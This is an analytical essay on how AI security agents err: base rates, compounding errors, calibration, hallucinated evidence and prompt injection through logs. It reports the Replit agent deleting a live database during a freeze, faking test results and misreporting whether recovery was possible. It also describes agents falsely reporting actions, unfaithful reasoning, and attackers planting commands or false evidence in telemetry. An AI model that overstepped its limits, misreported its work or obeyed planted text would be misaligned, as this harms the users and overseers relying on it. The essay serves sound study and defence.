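Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested majority voting on security alerts. They replayed four days of recorded logs from a staged attack and gave GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, 1,247 alerts to investigate, of which 225 belonged to the attack. The model could search the logs before dismissing each alert or escalating it to an analyst. The simplest of the five investigation methods they tried, a single pass with at most three searches, did best but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. A majority vote among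 three longer investigations missed 54.2%, although it used more than five times as many tokens.

A tester who finds a repeatable error can reproduce it and add a rule against it, but an attacker who finds it first can reproduce it too.

### How rare attacks are

People tend to leave out the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly malicious, but it has a large effect on what an agent's error rates mean. For example, a hypothetical company has 10,000 sign-ins a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its agent locks the account in 99% of the malicious cases and 1% of the legitimate ones.

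| Sign-ins per day | Agent locks the account | Agent leaves it alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Legitimate | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109.8 | 9,890.2 | 10,000 |

The agent locks out about 10 attackers and 100 legitimate users. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are malicious, is 9.9 / 109.8, or 9%. Its accuracy is 99%, which is lower than the 99.9% accuracy of an agent that never locks anyone out.

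Catching every attacker would raise precision only to 9.1%, so almost all of the improvement has to come from fewer wrongful locks. To reach 90% precision, the agent could wrongly lock only about 1.1 users a day, a false-positive rate of 0.011%. That rate is also hard to verify, because a tester would need about 27,000 legitimate sign-ins without a single wrongful lock to be 95% confident that it is no higher.

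Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to earlier security software. He used Bayes' theorem, in which I stands for an intrusion and A for an alarm:

P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(not I) × P(A|not I)]

Axelsson assumed a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so 1 record in 50,000 is part of an intrusion. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless records, 66% of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit the usefulness of intrusion detectors, because staff who see mostly false alarms learn to ignore them all.

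Developers still run into the base-rate problem. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected, which they later traced to the base rate. Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the field still has no clear idea of what counts as a low false-alarm rate.

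The illustrative rates are close to those of a current system. Tsegai and colleagues' agent, AIDA, missed 3.1% of the attack alerts in their test. Their published scores imply 12 false alarms among the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. Its precision was 95% in a test where 18% of the alerts belonged to an attack. With the same error rates and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, its precision would be about 8%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that precision looks misleadingly good when a test contains too many attacks.

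Supporters of such agents can answer that an ordinary detector would screen the sign-ins first and pass on only those that look suspicious. If it passed on 200 of the 10,000 sign-ins, including all 10 malicious ones, an agent with the same error rates would reach a precision of 84%. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a simulation in which 57% of the alerts that reached the language model contained a real attack.

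The answer is right about the base rate but optimistic about the error rates. The 190 remaining legitimate sign-ins are those that resemble an attack, such as one by an employee who really is abroad with a new phone, so the agent will probably misjudge more than 1% of them. Human analysts face the same difficulty. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that investigate incidents, estimates that experienced analysts detect 85–90% of real attacks and correctly reject 70–80% of false alarms. An agent with a false-positive rate of a few percent on such cases would be a clear improvement on human analysts, even if its precision looked poor.

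Filtering also makes missed attacks more serious, since nobody may look again at an alert the agent has closed. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* found that the model removed false positives effectively but often closed real attacks as well. But in *Prompting the Priorities* (2025), models that ranked software vulnerabilities overrated their severity more often than they underrated it. A security team therefore needs both the false-positive and false-negative rates for its own task, and cannot assume that a model will err on the side of caution.

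### Errors over many steps

An investigation takes several decisions, and an error in any one of them can make the result wrong. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time will complete about 82% of its cases (0.99²⁰) without an error, assuming its errors are independent and it never corrects them. To complete 99% of its cases without an error, it would have to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

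Neither assumption is safe. The steps may not fail independently, even if each still fails in 1% of cases. The agent could then complete anywhere from 80% of cases without error, if no case contains two failures, to 99%, if all the failures fall in the same 1% of cases. The figure for independent failures is near the bottom of this range, so correlated errors usually mean more cases without error. But the remaining cases then tend to contain errors at many steps, and a second attempt at them will probably fail too.

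Tsegai and colleagues' results show this pattern. If the five methods' errors had been independent, all five would have missed the same attack alert about 9 times, given their separate miss rates. They did so 26 times, and 20 of those alerts came from scans of WordPress, a program for running websites. An intruder who favored that technique would have a good chance of getting past all five methods. However, all five used the same model, and two different models might share fewer errors.

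Errors can also make later errors more likely. One of the five methods, ReAct, uses each search result to choose the next search. It escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when every search had returned something, but only 11.9% after two searches had come back empty. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing, but the model tended to treat it as a sign that nothing had happened. Some of the gap may also exist because alerts with few related records are harder to judge anyway.

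An agent that notices and repairs half of its errors would complete about 90% of its 20-step cases instead of 82%. But a review can also make a correct decision wrong. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own verdicts, it corrected 16 wrong decisions and made 79 correct ones wrong. In most of these changes, the model had found no new evidence and had only reinterpreted what it already had. In a variant where it wrote and answered checking questions, it corrected 25 decisions and made 132 wrong.

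AIDA did better by separating the roles. One copy of the model proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. The third copy corrected 31 proposed verdicts and did not change any correct verdict to a wrong one. The design also requires stronger evidence for closing an alert than for escalating it.

AIDA's success is hard to interpret because its designers had studied how the other methods failed on the same alerts. The attack alerts were also unusually easy to separate from the harmless ones in hindsight. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so a script that escalated everything from those two rules would have missed fewer attacks and raised fewer false alarms than AIDA. The agents did not have this information, and the comparison between them is still informative,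 but the 3.1% miss rate may not hold on another network.

Recovery also depends on feedback. A coding agent's mistake often causes a test to fail, but an agent that suspends the wrong employee gets a success message because the suspension itself worked.

### An experiment with phone permissions

*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, by Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) at ETH Zurich and Huawei, reports the largest of these experiments on access decisions. In it, 307 smartphone users in Britain and the United States each wrote a short privacy statement, such as a preference to share location only for navigation. They then made 14,682 decisions in total on whether to give one of 14 well-known apps access to the camera, contacts, location or another resource. Some requests included a scenario, while the rest gave only the name of the app and the resource.

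The researchers first compared the majority of users' choices with those of six models that had not seen a privacy statement: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Mistral Medium 3, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Agreement ranged from 75% for DeepSeek to 86% for GPT-4.1. All six models granted the requests that an app needed for what the user was doing. They differed on six requests that the researchers considered unjustified. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all of these, while Grok and DeepSeek each refused three, fewer than the majority of users did.

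A model's agreement with the majority is a poor guide to its agreement with a particular person. Mistral agreed with one participant in only 27% of decisions. Adding each participant's privacy statement to the input raised GPT-4o's average agreement with individuals from 66% to 70% and Mistral's from 67% to 70%. Agreement rose by more than 50 percentage points for a few participants but fell by as much as 33 points for others, often because their statements contradicted their own choices.

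A disagreement does not always mean the model is wrong, so participants reviewed some of GPT-4o's decisions and its reasons for them. In 611 cases, the participant had allowed what the model denied, or the reverse. After the review, participants preferred the model's choice in 49% of these cases and rejected it in 42%. They were more likely to accept it when it was stricter than their own.

The researchers used these answers to estimate a success rate. For requests without a scenario, GPT-4o agreed with participants 71% of the time. Participants changed their minds to agree with the model in 55% of the remaining cases, and counting these as successes raised the estimate to 87%. The estimates range from 79% to 99% across the types of request and with the researchers' own judgment as an alternative standard. Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether participants changed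 their minds because the model's decision was correct or because its explanation was persuasive.

The results apply to phone permissions, and the study assumed that no app tried to trick the model and that each request was described truthfully. Phone permissions are also partly a matter of taste, whereas the identity of the person signing in to the finance account is a matter of fact.

### LLMAC and its test data

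*LLMAC* (Zisad, 2026) reports a much higher score, 98.5% accuracy, for Mistral 7B, a small model trained to grant or deny access. Of three conventional methods, attribute-based rules scored 58.5%, decisions by the resource owner 27.5% and role-based permissions 14.5%.

A program generated 10,000 artificial requests and computed the answers from seven policies for a university homework system, such as a rule that nobody may grade an assignment before it has two reviews. A program that applied those policies would therefore have scored 100%. The conventional methods did badly because the versions tested could not express the policies' conditions. A score of 14.5% on yes-or-no decisions is far worse than guessing.

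The test may not have required the model to learn the policies, because LLMAC's scores match those of a rule that allows every upload and denies everything else. A set of 200 requests could contain 26 uploads, all permitted; 38 requests to replace homework, 3 of them permitted; and 136 others, all forbidden. The rule would be wrong only about the 3 permitted replacements. Its accuracy would be 98.5% and, averaged over the two possible answers, its precision would be 99.1% and its recall 94.8%, which are the figures Zisad reports. Allowing all 200 requests would give an accuracy of 14.5%, the figure reported for permissions by role.

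This mix of requests is reconstructed from the published scores. The trained model may well apply the conditions correctly, but the test is no evidence that it does, because a one-line rule could pass it equally well. The 98.5% is therefore not comparable with the 75–86% in the ETH Zurich study, where people gave the answers and no formula could reproduce them.

### Calibration and deferral

An agent can defer uncertain cases to a human or another check, but it needs some measure of how certain it is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which promotes an alternative to language models for quick decisions, defines a model as calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the decisions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct.

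Language models are often poorly calibrated. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, cites research that found them systematically overconfident and found that further training by reinforcement learning made their calibration worse. A model may also ignore its own estimate. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers and found that models' stated confidence stayed stable, as it should, but that they still failed to abstain. Software outside the model, rather than the model itself, should therefore compare the confidence with a threshold.

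The software can estimate a model's confidence by asking it for a number, or by running it several times and counting how often the verdicts agree. Agreement between runs measures variability, so a model that gives the same wrong verdict every time will look certain. Groschupp and colleagues instead used the probability the model assigned to the token "allow" or "deny". For GPT-4o, this probability was higher on requests where more users had made the same choice (a correlation of 0.51), which suggests that a lower probability reflects real doubt. For GPT-4.1, the correlation was nearly zero and the average confidence was 97%. GPT-5's token probabilities were not available. A team that switches to a newer model may therefore lose the signal its software uses to decide when to defer.

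The researchers then set a threshold of 100% for granting access and 50% for denying it. GPT-4o decided 64% of the requests by itself and never granted one the user would have denied. But in 30% of those decisions, it denied a request the user would have allowed.

The absence of wrongful grants does not show that the confidence score can separate safe grants from unsafe ones. The study's other figures imply that GPT-4o, with the privacy statements, denied about 65% of all requests, almost exactly the share that it decided by itself at these thresholds. It must therefore have issued nearly all of its denials automatically and referred nearly all of its grants to the user. Asking the user before every grant is a sensible policy, but it does not require a confidence score.

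A threshold chosen on a test also works poorly in daily use if the base rate of attacks is different. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on a test in which half the sign-ins are malicious. When it reports 99% confidence in an attack, the odds of an attack are 99 to 1. In a company where only 10 of 10,000 sign-ins are malicious, the same evidence gives odds of about 1 to 10, so the true probability is 9%. An agent that locks accounts when the model reports more than 95% confidence would still lock this account, even though the sign-in is probably legitimate.

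Deferral does not catch errors that the model makes with high confidence. In another illustrative case, an agent makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and defers the 200 in which it is least confident to analysts. If 60 of the errors are among those 200, the other 800 decisions contain 40 errors, an error rate of 5% instead of 10%. If the model is 99% confident in each of those 40, as it may be after inventing a fact that settles the case, raising the confidence threshold for deferral will send mostly correct decisions to the analysts before it reaches the errors.

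The analysts will not see those 40 errors, because the agent does not send them the cases it decides alone. To measure the error rate above the threshold, someone has to check a random sample of those decisions against evidence the agent did not have, such as a call to the employee. Finding no errors in a sample of 300 would put the rate below about 1%.

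## How invented facts and faulty reasoning become actions

Two agents can miss the same share of attacks for different reasons. One may invent log entries, while the other reads the right entries but draws the wrong conclusions. An error rate does not distinguish these failures, although they need different remedies.

### Four kinds of failure

Hallucination is model output that presents a claim as fact when the claim is neither true nor supported by the evidence. It takes four forms in a security decision loop.

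An invented fact is a claim about evidence that does not exist. In the finance-account case, the agent might write that the account downloaded 2 GB of payroll files at 2:20 a.m., even though no log shows that download.

An agent invents an object when it gives the wrong name for an account, machine or address. For example, it might mean to isolate an employee's laptop, FIN-0412, but write FIN-0421. If no machine has that name, the tool returns an error and the agent can try again. If a colleague's laptop has that name, the tool isolates it and returns "success".

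In a faulty inference, the agent draws a wrong conclusion from true evidence. Suppose that within ten minutes, 300 employees try to sign in and fail, and the agent diagnoses password spraying. The failures are real, but an expired certificate on the company's sign-in server caused them. If the agent blocks the IP addresses the attempts came from, it shuts out the staff and leaves the certificate expired.

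An agent can falsely report its own actions. For example, it may try to end an intruder's sessions and get an "insufficient permission" error, but record that it ended them. The analyst on duty then closes the case while the intruder is still signed in.

Software can check an invented fact against the logs, an invented object against the company directory, and a false report against the record of tool calls. A faulty inference is harder to catch because no database lists the true causes of events. It is a hallucination only in the broad sense, since its premises may all be true.

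### One invented fact in the loop

Suppose the agent reads the finance employee's sign-in history and writes in its notes, "Someone signed in to two colleagues' accounts from the same foreign address last week." No log contains these sign-ins. The notes go back into the model's input at every later step, where the sentence looks the same as one copied from a tool result.

The agent's next query may expose the error, since searching last week's sign-ins for the foreign address would contradict the note. But the agent may instead accept the note and search the two colleagues' mailboxes for forwarding rules. One mailbox has a rule that sends invoices to the company's outside accountant. The rule is real, and it now looks like confirmation of an attack on three accounts.

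*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) describes 16 reasoning failures in models that diagnose cloud systems. In one, the model keeps a belief even after tool output contradicts it. In another, it invents a tool's output and treats it as real.

The agent then suspends all three accounts and gives the shared address as its reason. The tool checks only that the accounts exist and that the agent's role permits the action, so it returns "success" three times. At this step, the tool would reject an invented account name, but it would not detect an invented reason.

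Finally, the agent writes the incident record: "Three accounts compromised from one address, all suspended." The suspensions did happen, which makes the rest more believable. A week later, another agent searches past incidents, finds the record and treats the two colleagues as earlier victims. The search tool returned the record accurately, so checking its output wouldn't reveal the mistake. Someone would have to check the original sign-in logs to find it.

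*STAR*, a proposal for repairing diagnosis agents, also describes how errors spread from early evidence to the final diagnosis. It divides an investigation into four stages, evidence, hypotheses, analysis and decision, so that a repair can start at the stage where the error arose.

Even real tool output can mislead an agent if its query is wrong. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that test a connection on the wrong port (the number that identifies a service on a machine). The connection fails, as it should, and the agents take the failure as evidence of a fault in the system.

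### An experiment on alert investigation

An invented fact can also pass from one model call to the next. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes an investigation built from three calls to one model. The first call chooses searches of the logs, the second summarizes the results and the third gives a verdict. The third call receives only the summary. If the summary contains an invented login, the model has no log to check it against and can at most request another round of searches. The prompt for the summary includes the rule "Never invent data", but the model may not follow it.

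The researchers took two 30-minute sets of logs from one web server, one recorded during an attack and the other during a quiet period. They made up an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour". Four inexpensive models investigated each set 100 times.

| Model | Attack logs: "malicious" | Attack logs: "benign" | Quiet logs: "benign" | Quiet logs: "malicious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
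| Qwen3 30B | 95% | 3% | 85% | 1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94% | 0% | 89% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 4% | 52% | 0% |

The remaining verdicts were "uncertain". GPT-5-mini returned that verdict for the quiet logs every time, although it had requested a second round of searches in 98 of the 100 runs. When the researchers gave the models only the alert and an overview of the logs, with no searches, no model identified the attack. GPT-5-mini and Claude almost always returned "uncertain", Qwen did so in 65% of runs, and Gemma classified everything as benign.

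The result supports the use of agents because the searches made a large difference and the models very rarely declared an attack when there was none. But the 800 runs cover only two sets of logs, so they measure repeatability better than they measure how the models would handle other attacks. Eilertsen and colleagues also scored only the verdict, so a run that reached "malicious" through an invented login would count as correct.

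One sample output shows how a correct verdict can come with a harmful detail. The summary reports 286 failed logins for the user "daryl" from the address 127.0.0.1, and lists that address among the signs of compromise, which defenders often search for or block. But 127.0.0.1 is the address a computer uses for itself, so it can't identify an outside attacker, and blocking it could stop the server's own programs from communicating. A separate sample, from the call that gives the verdict, sensibly recommends resetting daryl's password.

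### Right diagnoses without the evidence

Engineers who repair cloud systems also work backwards from symptoms to causes. Researchers in that field have begun to evaluate the evidence an agent collects, as well as its answer.

Wang and colleagues created 754 faults of 57 types in two test applications, the online shop OnlineBoutique and the ticket-booking system TrainTicket. They recorded what the standard diagnostic tools returned during each fault and had 11 models investigate the recordings. For each fault, annotators listed the facts an investigator would have to establish, including any alternative routes. A diagnosis was correct if it named both the faulty component and the type of fault. On average, the models were correct in 59% of the shop's cases and 49% of the ticket system's. The best scores were 78% and 68%.

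The combined results for two of the models on OnlineBoutique are below. The middle two rows are published figures, and the other two follow from the models' overall accuracy.

| Result | GPT-5 | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, complete evidence | 35% | 33% |
| Right diagnosis, incomplete evidence | 33% | 9% |
| Wrong diagnosis, complete evidence | 4% | 22% |
| Wrong diagnosis, incomplete evidence | 28% | 36% |

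GPT-5 was right in 68% of cases and the much smaller Qwen3-14B in 42%. Almost all of GPT-5's lead comes from cases in which it named the right cause without collecting all the evidence for it. Qwen's most distinctive weakness, shown in the third row, was drawing the wrong conclusion after finding every required fact.

Wang and colleagues audited 100 runs, from three models, in which the agent reached the right diagnosis on apparently incomplete evidence. In 73, the agent stopped at a revealing error message without tracing it to its source. This may not be bad reasoning, since an experienced engineer might also rely on a familiar message, and the researchers accept that such messages often point to the right fault. In 22, the evidence still fitted more than one cause and the agent guessed. In the other five, the agent used a valid route that the annotators had missed. The test made guessing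 easier than it would be in practice, because each agent received a list of the possible components and fault types.

The missing evidence matters more once the agent has to act on its diagnosis. In one TrainTicket case, the agent correctly concluded that a service was using the wrong port, 34001, for its database, but it never looked up the database's actual port, 3306. To repair the fault, it would have had to guess. It might well have guessed 3306, the usual port for that kind of database, but guessing the usual port would fail on a system with an unusual configuration.

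The software around a model affects how much the model checks. In a simple loop, GLM-5.1 collected complete evidence in 38% of TrainTicket cases and was right in 55%. When it ran inside Codex, a program built for coding agents, it collected complete evidence in 81% and was right in 67%, using about 1.6 times as many tokens.

In a larger experiment with weaker models, Riddell and colleagues had six open models make 48,000 attempts at diagnosing faults in two systems, using prepared alerts and a map of how the components were connected. Even with three guesses, the best result for naming both the component and the type of fault was 36% on one system and 9% on the other.

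The models also had to state the path by which the fault had spread, and the researchers checked whether that path existed on the map. In one step-by-step workflow, Qwen 3 4B's first guess was right in 27% of cases on the easier system, but its path was valid in only 1%. So in at least 26% of cases, it gave the right diagnosis without a valid path. Across both systems, the model looked up the connections in fewer than a quarter of its runs with this workflow.

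Riddell and colleagues had GPT-5 label failures in 3,073 runs to find out which ones went with wrong answers. It found about five of the 16 kinds of failure in an average run. Correct answers were at least 45% less likely when the model settled on one explanation too early, repeated itself without progress, chose its evidence arbitrarily or kept a belief that later evidence contradicted. These are correlations, and two of the researchers checked only 30 of the labelled runs, though their agreement was high.

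Runs in which the agent treated imagined tool output as real were not consistently more or less likely to reach the correct answer. They were correct more often than other runs in one workflow and far less often in another. An analyst therefore cannot infer from invented evidence that the diagnosis is wrong, or from a correct diagnosis that the evidence was real.

True evidence can also mislead models. When Riddell and colleagues withheld alerts about calls between services, the models' accuracy usually rose. With those alerts, the models had tended to focus on the calls and ignore other connections, such as two services running on the same machine.

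Scoring methods can hide such mistakes. In an example from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a model's answer attributed a failed file upload to a generic problem with a "backend service, API, or database". The actual cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. The answer still scored highly because it shared many words with the correct one. *DataTrace* (2026) also cites a test, OpenRCA 2.0, in which many correct identifications were not grounded in evidence.

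One remedy is to have ordinary code collect the evidence instead of the model. In *EviRCA* (2026), such code detects anomalies and extracts the relevant telemetry, and the model only reasons over the result. The model can still misstate what it receives, but it no longer decides how to search or writes the search code. Fixed evidence also makes failures easier to classify. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) separates cases where the evidence was present and the system reasoned badly from cases where the extracted data did not lead to the true cause. A security team might address the first kind of failure with a better model or a second opinion, but it would need better logs to address the second.

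### What an explanation can show

Agents usually give a reason for each decision, but that reason is also generated text and doesn't necessarily describe the calculation that produced the decision. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes that calculation. An unfaithful explanation can still be true. For example, an agent might suspend an account because of the employee's country, then cite a forwarding rule that really exists.

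Reasoning can influence an action only if it comes before the action. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu's planning system, described below, uses reasoning both before and after. Its prompt asks the model to think step by step and then return an "Action" and an "Explanation". If the model writes these in that order, the action is already part of its input when it begins to explain.

The reasoning a model writes before its answer can also omit what influenced that answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, the written reasoning appeared to reach the answer without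 the hint. Both models date from early 2025, and exam questions differ from security cases, so these rates may not apply to current agents.

Software can catch an explanation that contradicts the decision. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) describes a judge that rejects an answer if the reasoning contradicts itself or the final label, for example if the reasoning concludes that a causal claim is invalid but the label is "valid". But an unfaithful explanation can be consistent with both itself and the decision, and it would then pass this check.

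An analyst can best use the agent's explanation as a list of claims to verify. If the agent writes that someone created a forwarding rule four minutes after the sign-in, the analyst can look for the rule. Wang and colleagues score agents in a similar way, by their tool calls and the results, and disregard the agents' accounts of their own reasoning.

If the forwarding rule exists and points to theft, suspending the account is justified even if the agent's explanation doesn't reflect what led it to act. To trust the agent with the next thousand cases, however, the analyst needs to know what it reacts to. An agent that suspends contractors more readily than permanent staff may give a plausible reason every time, and no single explanation would reveal the pattern.

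Repeated trials can reveal which evidence affects an agent's decision. A tester can change one detail, such as a person's job title from "contractor" to "permanent employee", and run the same case again. Because the model's answers vary, the tester needs many runs of each version. If the agent suspends the contractor in 18 of 20 runs and the permanent employee in 9 of 20, the title affects the decision even if no explanation mentions it.

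### The Replit database

The best-known false report by an agent comes from software development. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, which hosts programming tools. He posted on X that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze in which he had told it to change nothing.

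According to Lemkin, the agent then told him he could not restore the data, but he tried Replit's rollback function and it worked. He also complained that the agent had earlier created fake data and false test results that hid faults in the program. In his screenshots, the agent wrote that it had run the command without permission and had "panicked" on seeing empty query results.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, calling it unacceptable and saying it "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Masad also said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, and pointed out that Replit could restore a project from backups.

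The deletion was a failure to limit the agent's authority, since it held credentials for a database it had been told not to touch. The agent's later false statement about the rollback could have made the damage permanent. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have rebuilt the data by hand or given up on it. Masad's remark about documentation suggests that the model did not know how Replit's backups worked and produced a plausible answer. That explanation fits less well with the fake test results Lemkin described, but the evidence for those is his own posts and screenshots.

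The agent's claim that it panicked is no better evidence. A model asked why it did something wrong will write an explanation that fits the conversation, and people often blame such mistakes on panic. The empty query results may well have contributed, but only the sequence of tool calls, or repeated trials with the same input, could show that.

Lemkin discovered the false report by testing it. A security analyst can similarly check whether the intruder's sessions have ended. Software can also copy each tool's result into the incident record without passing it through the model, which prevents an agent from recording "success" after a refusal. Copying results does not help with a claim like the one about the rollback, where the agent had no tool result to misreport.

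### Abstaining when candidate actions disagree

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, propose an algorithm that tries to stop bad actions before they enter a plan. It builds a plan for recovering from an intrusion, one action at a time:

1. The model reads the logs, a description of the system and the actions chosen so far, and proposes several candidate actions.
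2. The model predicts how much longer recovery would take after each candidate.
3. Software measures how closely these predictions agree.
4. If agreement is above a threshold, the software chooses the candidate with the shortest predicted time. Otherwise it abstains.
5. After abstaining, the software collects feedback on the action it would have chosen, from an expert or from a trial in a digital twin (a virtual copy of the network). It adds the feedback to the model's input and returns to step 1.

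The process ends when the model judges that recovery is complete, and a human operator then receives the plan.

Hammar and colleagues call an action hallucinated if it does not reduce the expected time left to complete the task, assuming that every later choice is the best possible. Patching a nonexistent vulnerability and shutting down a healthy server both fit this definition. Because the definition considers only an action's effect, an action that helps by luck is not hallucinated, even if the model invented the reason for it.

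For N candidates with predicted times T₁ to T_N and an average of T̄, the measure of agreement is

λ = exp(−(β/N) × Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)²)

It equals 1 if all the predictions are the same and falls toward 0 as they spread out, at a rate set by the constant β. With β at 0.9, predictions of 10, 11 and 12 give about 0.55, while 5, 60 and 120 give practically 0.

The experiments used three candidates and a very strict threshold of 0.9. Predictions of 10, 10 and 11 give only 0.82, so if the model predicts in whole numbers, all three must be identical to pass. The candidates then tie for the shortest time and the software picks one at random, so the predictions only test for agreement and do not help find the best action.

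The formula also compares predicted times rather than the actions or the reasons for them. If the model invents a compromised server and proposes three ways to isolate it, all with the same predicted time, λ is 1 and the action goes into the plan. Deferral based on confidence has the same weakness.

The guarantee limits how often the software fails to abstain. The researchers collect n sets of candidates from which the algorithm would have chosen a hallucinated action. They pick a tolerated probability κ and set the threshold at the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − κ)⌉-th smallest value of λ among these sets. They used 100 sets and a κ of 5%, so the threshold is the 96th smallest value. If a new set that would lead to a hallucinated action comes from the same distribution, and the sets are independent, it has at most a 5% chance of getting past the threshold.

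This guarantee does not mean that at most 5% of the chosen actions are hallucinated. Suppose 10% of candidate sets would lead to a hallucinated action. If the threshold lets through 5% of those and 50% of the other sets, about 1% of the chosen actions are hallucinated. If it lets through only 5% of the other sets too, the share is still 10%, and the software is merely slower. The guarantee holds in both cases, so a buyer would also need to know how often the software abstains when it would have chosen a good action.

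The assumption about the distribution is strong in security, because a new kind of attack or a different network may produce hallucinations on which the model's answers agree more often than they did in the collection. Retries also make the assumption less likely to hold, because each one adds feedback to the input. If ten attempts in a row would each lead to a hallucinated action, and each action has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%.

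A second result, on learning from feedback, bounds the regret, which is the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best action. After K attempts, the expected regret is at most C√(|A| K ln K), where |A| is the number of possible actions and C is a constant. The bound grows more slowly than K, so the average expected shortfall per attempt shrinks toward zero. But the proof assumes that the model chooses each action with exactly the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence, and that the feedback is an unbiased numerical score. No language model is known to meet the first condition, and the experiments used written feedback.

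Hammar and colleagues tested the system on 25 incidents from four public datasets. It used a small, 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that they had trained for incident response, and they compared it with the full DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. Their system needed 12.02 actions on average to complete a recovery, while the next best, Gemini, needed 16.21. Without abstention, the share of hallucinated actions rose from 2% to 6%.

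"Recovery time" in these results is measured in actions, not minutes, so disconnecting a cable counts the same as rebuilding a server. It also excludes the time spent on feedback, which the system requested 2.24 times on average. About half of these requests were unnecessary.

Much of the advantage seems to come from feedback and prediction. With neither, the small model needed about 21 actions, more than Gemini. The feedback in the experiments was a written explanation of why an action would or would not work. A security team would have to get that explanation from an expert, who might be unavailable at night, or from a digital twin accurate enough to predict the real network. The system also uses the model to determine when recovery is complete, without a check on agreement, so an error there would end the plan too early.

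## When attackers control what the agent reads

The errors described so far are accidental, but an intruder can also cause them deliberately, because the people a security agent investigates write much of what it reads.

When a sign-in fails, the server usually records the username entered, which can be almost any text. Attackers may also have written the text in phishing emails, help-desk tickets and the names of files on an infected laptop. Shah (2026) points out in *LogJack* that anyone whose input makes an application fail can get text into its logs, since error messages tend to quote the input. An attacker needs no password or special permission to do this.

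A company can limit a writing assistant to its own documents, but a security agent has to read suspicious emails to do its job. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls the input of such an agent "hostile by construction".

### Instructions and false evidence

Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that the model treats as an instruction. It can work because the model receives its operator's orders and the evidence as one sequence of tokens, and nothing reliably stops it from following instructions in the evidence. In the finance-account case, the thief could use the forwarding rule's name to instruct any automated reviewer to close the alert. If the model complies, the agent becomes a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*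 (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of web security, puts prompt injection and confused-deputy attacks in the same category.

False evidence misleads the model without giving it any instructions. The thief controls the employee's mailbox, so he could open a help-desk ticket in her name that mentions a trip abroad. A model that ignored every planted command would still read that ticket, and a careful human analyst might draw the same wrong conclusion from it. In Meta's account-recovery case, too, the impostors relied on a false claim about an email address rather than a hidden command.

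An attacker can also create misleading evidence without writing anything persuasive. Someone who enters wrong passwords for 300 accounts produces 300 accurate log entries, which together make a staged emergency look real.

Developers can train a model to ignore commands in the evidence it reads. The evidence may also be false, so an agent needs to confirm it with a source that the attacker cannot write to. Attackers sometimes combine commands with false evidence by planting text that gives a false diagnosis and recommends a repair.

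### An experiment on manipulated telemetry

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an outsider could use telemetry to steer an IT operations agent into a harmful repair. These agents diagnose and repair faults in running systems, and earlier research had assumed that the telemetry they read was truthful. The simulated attacker had no password or inside knowledge and could use only the application's public interface.

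The planted text gave a plausible but wrong cause for a fault and suggested a remedy that would weaken the system. The researchers call this "adversarial reward-hacking", because it offers the agent an easy way to finish its task.

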